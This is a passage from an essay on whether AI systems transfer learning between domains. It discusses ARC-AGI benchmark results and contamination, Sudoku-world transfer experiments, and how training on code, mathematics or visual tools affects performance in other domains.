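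Routing between complete specialists is less sensitive to differences in their starting points than merging their parameters, because it combines only their predictions. Kumaresan started three specialists from different points in Pythia's original training. The fused model's improvement over the starting model fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%, although the router became less certain and gave the code specialist 11% of the weight on fiction. But the starting points all came from one training run, and the specialists all predicted tokens from the same vocabulary, unlike a speech recogniser and an arm controller.

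Because they started from the same model, the parts of these systems were also never independent narrow systems. FlexOlmo's public model trained on 1 trillion tokens of general web text before each specialist trained on 50 billion more, so the specialists had about 95% of their training in common. They began with a shared representation learned from many domains, much like the shared encoder in Tripuraneni and colleagues' mathematical analysis. The specialists often still needed general data during their own training to stay useful. Morrison and colleagues found that a mathematics specialist trained only on mathematical instructions scored 15.7% on tests of conversation, while one trained on a mix of mathematical and general instructions scored 40.9%.

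These experiments therefore support separate training as a way to extend a model that is already broad. For the household robot, that would mean training the detector and the arm controller from copies of one model that had already learned about images, language and movement, rather than joining the parts it has now.

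## Learning in one domain, tested in another

If transfer is a separate capacity from skill, researchers should be able to measure it by giving a system an unfamiliar task and recording how much its earlier learning helps. This is difficult with a model trained on most of the internet, because its training data may already include the task.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that tests of skill reveal little about intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with unlimited training data or by writing their own knowledge into the program. A person who plays chess well must have learned how, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program's strength may come from its programmers' knowledge or from millions of practice games, so it reveals little about what else the program could learn. Adding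 more tests doesn't help if developers can prepare for each one in advance.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, experience is what it gets from practising the task, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from that practice. Suppose two household robots become equally good at catching spiders, and both start with 100 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 100 units of practice and the other 900. Priors and experience add up to 200 for the first robot and 1,000 for the second, so on this task the first counts as five times as intelligent.

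Taylor and Stone's transfer ratio credits a system for whatever its earlier tasks contribute, whereas Chollet's formula treats the knowledge a system brings to a new task as a prior and divides by it. Under Chollet's formula, a robot that has spent years lowering lids onto pans gets less credit for quickly learning to lower a glass than a robot that learns just as quickly but has never handled a lid.

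Chollet also distinguishes the process that learns from the "skill program" it produces, such as AlphaZero's finished chess player. Finished modules are skill programs, so a system assembled from them has to get its intelligence from something else, such as an orchestrator that can learn, or services like Drexler's that build new services.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions Chollet's definition of intelligence. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet wanted a definition useful for building tests, and he accepts that other definitions may also be valid.

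### Puzzles nobody has practised

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning the first grid in a pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line continues until it meets a red obstacle and then rebounds. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas that young children have, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. This keeps priors and experience low, and roughly equal for everyone. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

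The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. This was a kind of assembly, since it arranged fixed parts in new orders.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later contest, describes a more surprising result. For each puzzle, a system called CompressARC starts with a network of only 76,000 random parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Its makers chose a design that suits grids, but the network could not have used anything learned from another task. ARC-AGI therefore measures how well a system learns from very little data, and transfer is just one way to do that.

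ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format as the first version but needs more steps of reasoning. People spend about 300 seconds on a puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and has at most seven kinds of action, including clicking on a square and undoing the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so the player has to use what it learned on one level to solve the next. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so it penalises blind trial and error but not thinking between moves.

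### Scores in late 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, leading AI models scored below 1% on it. By November 2026, the best models had nearly solved all three versions of ARC-AGI, as ARC Prize's *Results* show.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
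| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the puzzles, but their scores on the games are about 70 points apart. Whatever made Inkling good at finding a rule from examples did little to help it find one by exploring.

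The score on the games also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from move to move. The better harness supplied memory but no knowledge of the games, so the headline of Constantin (2026), which highlights this gap, goes too far in saying *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The result still gives some support to the case for combining systems, since a change in the harness greatly improved what the model could do with abilities it already had.

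With that harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. This is impressive by Chollet's standard, because moves are the experience the game provides. ARC Prize does not call the model generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model is a real advance, and says the main unknown is how robust its models of unfamiliar worlds are.

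Smaller systems can learn the games too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an open model without internet access. The system did no training on the test games. Its agents tested their guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. This partly provides the learning in use that Hassabis and Voss found missing from current systems, although the agents store what they learn in the files and the model doesn't change. Notes from one game would help with another only if the games had something in common, which the designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent.

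### Has the model seen it before?

The designers of the first two versions of ARC guarded against memorisation by making every puzzle different and keeping the final test private. Chollet and colleagues think this is no longer enough. They tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC data.

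A model can also be over-prepared without having seen any of the private puzzles. Developers can ask it to invent puzzles in the same style, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, train the model on its own successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. After that, most private puzzles will resemble something in its training. In 2019 Chollet chose puzzles that seemed hard to generate artificially, to stop developers from raising a model's skill simply by training it on more data, but language models later made such puzzles much easier to generate. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this over-preparation has happened, but they can't tell whether any company did it on purpose or how much it raised the scores.

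The games in ARC-AGI-3 leave out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". The designers also compared each game with existing video games and with the others in the set, using a test based on program length. If two games each take 200 lines of code to solve, and a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably share too much. This test roughly measures Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements.

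Such precautions make a high score more convincing, but they cannot show how much preparation went into it. In the six months between the release of the games and GPT-6 Astra's result, developers could have built their own practice games. Contest results have the same limitation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Keeping the puzzles private rules out copied answers, but a year of practice on similar puzzles may account for part of the rise.

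### New combinations and new rules

Researchers can avoid the problem of prior exposure by inventing a world and training a network in it from scratch, because they then know everything the network has seen. Gangloff and Hůla (2026) did this with a kind of Sudoku in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*. Every world is a 6 by 6 grid in which each row and column contains each of the numbers 1 to 6 once, with two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One rule forbids equal numbers a chess knight's move apart. Another makes each number in row 6 equal to 3 more than the number in the same column of row 1, starting again at 1 after 6.

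They trained small networks, with just over a million parameters, to complete partly filled grids, using 2,000 puzzles from each of 500 such worlds. One kind of network received no information about the extra rules and had to infer what it could from the numbers in the grid. A second received a short description of the rules in symbols, and a third received two solved puzzles from the same world. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles that each kind completed without error.

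| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Two groups of rules that had never occurred together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule, when training included similar rules | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule, when training had never paired some of its elements | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

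The networks had almost no trouble with new combinations of familiar rules, provided that they had seen rules of those kinds together in training. This is encouraging for combining narrow systems, and it agrees with Wiedemer and colleagues' result about new combinations of known parts. Accuracy dropped when the test mixed two groups of rules that had been kept separate in training, even though the networks had practised every rule in both groups.

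The bottom row shows results for networks trained on rules that linked two rows of the grid, but never on a rule that linked two columns. When the description named a column rule, the network that received the description did much worse than the one given no information about the rules. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the network had come to depend on the description. In training, the description was always correct and familiar, so the network never had to work out the rules from the grid, and it had no other way to find them when the description was unfamiliar.

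Two remedies support this explanation. Leaving out the description for a random half of the training puzzles raised the score from 34.6% to 58.8%, though scores on familiar rules fell by one or two points. Including other column links in 100 of the 500 training worlds raised the score to 79.0%. In a similar test with twice as many training worlds but no added column links, the network with descriptions still scored below the one with no information. The right variety of training data mattered more than the quantity, as Tripuraneni and colleagues' mathematics would suggest and as Kareer and colleagues found with robots.

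The description is much like the detector's list of labels in the household robot. It worked best of all when the labels meant something familiar, and worst when they didn't. An arm controller that has always received correct labels might fail in the same way the first time the detector reports something "alive and fragile". Giving it a few examples, or training it without labels some of the time, might work better. But Gangloff and Hůla tested only one type of small network, and whether the description or the examples scored higher also depends on how long training lasts. Large language models may behave differently.

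### From mathematics and code to other subjects

Researchers can't retrain the largest models from scratch for every test of transfer, but they can compare a model before and after it trains on one domain. Both versions share the same earlier training on internet data, so that training alone can't explain a difference between them. However, the new training may bring out something the model had already learned.

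Code is a natural domain to train on, because programs spell out reasoning step by step. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% relative to models trained without it. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found that a larger share of code helped with mathematics and with tasks that need a structured answer, but could harm tasks that depend on grammar or on facts about the world. These were small models by late 2026 standards, and the benefit probably depends on how much ordinary text the code displaces.

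When a model trains on mathematics, the training method can matter as much as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other domains. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained one model, Qwen3-14B, further on mathematics alone by two methods. The model either imitated worked solutions or learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward for correct answers.

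The version trained by reinforcement learning generally improved in other fields too, while the version trained to imitate solutions often lost some of its general ability. Huan and colleagues found that imitation also changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. This makes sense, because imitation pushes a model towards someone else's wording at every step, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model could already produce and can leave the rest largely unchanged.

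Mathematical knowledge may not be what carried over. A model that learns to check its work and try another approach when it gets stuck could do the same on a physics problem or a timetable. Chollet and colleagues argue that current reasoning models do well where the underlying model already has knowledge of the field and the answers can be checked. On that view, practice at mathematics helps a model use knowledge it has from elsewhere, but would do little in a field where it has almost none.

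### From screens to visual search

Imitation doesn't always damage other skills, as Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVisTool*, found when they trained models to use visual tools. The tools could crop an image, enlarge part of it or display a web page from its code. There were five domains:

- answering questions about charts
- answering questions about tables
- finding a tiny target to click on a computer screen
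- visual search, or finding small details in a large picture
- writing code that reproduces a web page from an image

The training examples were demonstrations by a stronger model. Xiang and colleagues kept only those with a right answer and useful tool results, meaning results that raised another model's success rate on the same question by at least 25 percentage points. They then trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on one domain each, and another copy on all five. The table gives each copy's score with tools, out of 100.

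| Training | Charts | Screens | Tables | Visual search | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Charts | 46.6 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Screens | 41.4 | 36.3 | 38.7 | 52.8 | 39.1 |
| Tables | 45.7 | 20.5 | 38.9 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| Visual search | 45.7 | 23.3 | 40.9 | 57.3 | 21.6 |
| Web pages | 41.6 | 18.2 | 38.5 | 42.2 | 44.6 |
| All five | 49.3 | 31.6 | 43.1 | 59.4 | 45.5 |

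Training on screens raised the visual search score from 38.7 to 52.8. Training on visual search slightly lowered the score on screens and cut the score on web pages from 42.0 to 21.6. Xiang and colleagues think this is because visual search teaches a model to keep cropping small areas, which is a poor way to copy the layout of a whole page.

The table has 20 cases in which a copy of the model was trained on one domain and tested on another. Scores rose in all 12 cases that tested charts, tables or visual search and fell in all eight that tested screens or web pages, whichever other domain the copy had trained on.

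Such regular gains suggest a common cause, and part of it is probably that the model was learning to use tools at all. Before training, it scored 34.6 on charts without tools and only 28.4 with them. But training on web pages also raised its scores above the no-tools baseline, by 7.0 points on charts and 9.5 on tables, so learning to use tools at all doesn't explain the whole gain. Cropping images well may be a broad skill that many visual tasks share, much as reading is for people.

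Transfer depended on its direction in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' experiments too, where training on mathematics helped with programming but training on code harmed mathematics. A single transfer score for a model would therefore be misleading. The effect depends on the domain the model learned from, the domain it is tested in and how it learned, and an average over many pairs of domains can hide large losses in some of them.

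Xiang and colleagues' table also allows a comparison between joint training and an assembly of specialists. Suppose a perfect switch sent every question to the copy that had trained on its domain. The five scores would be 46.6, 36.3, 38.9, 57.3 and 44.6, an average of 44.7. The copy that trained on everything averaged 45.8, about one point higher, but it also had more training in total. For a sixth domain, the switch would have no matching specialist and would have to pick one of the five, and a bad choice could lower the score sharply. On web pages, the visual-search specialist scores about half what the model scored before any of this training.
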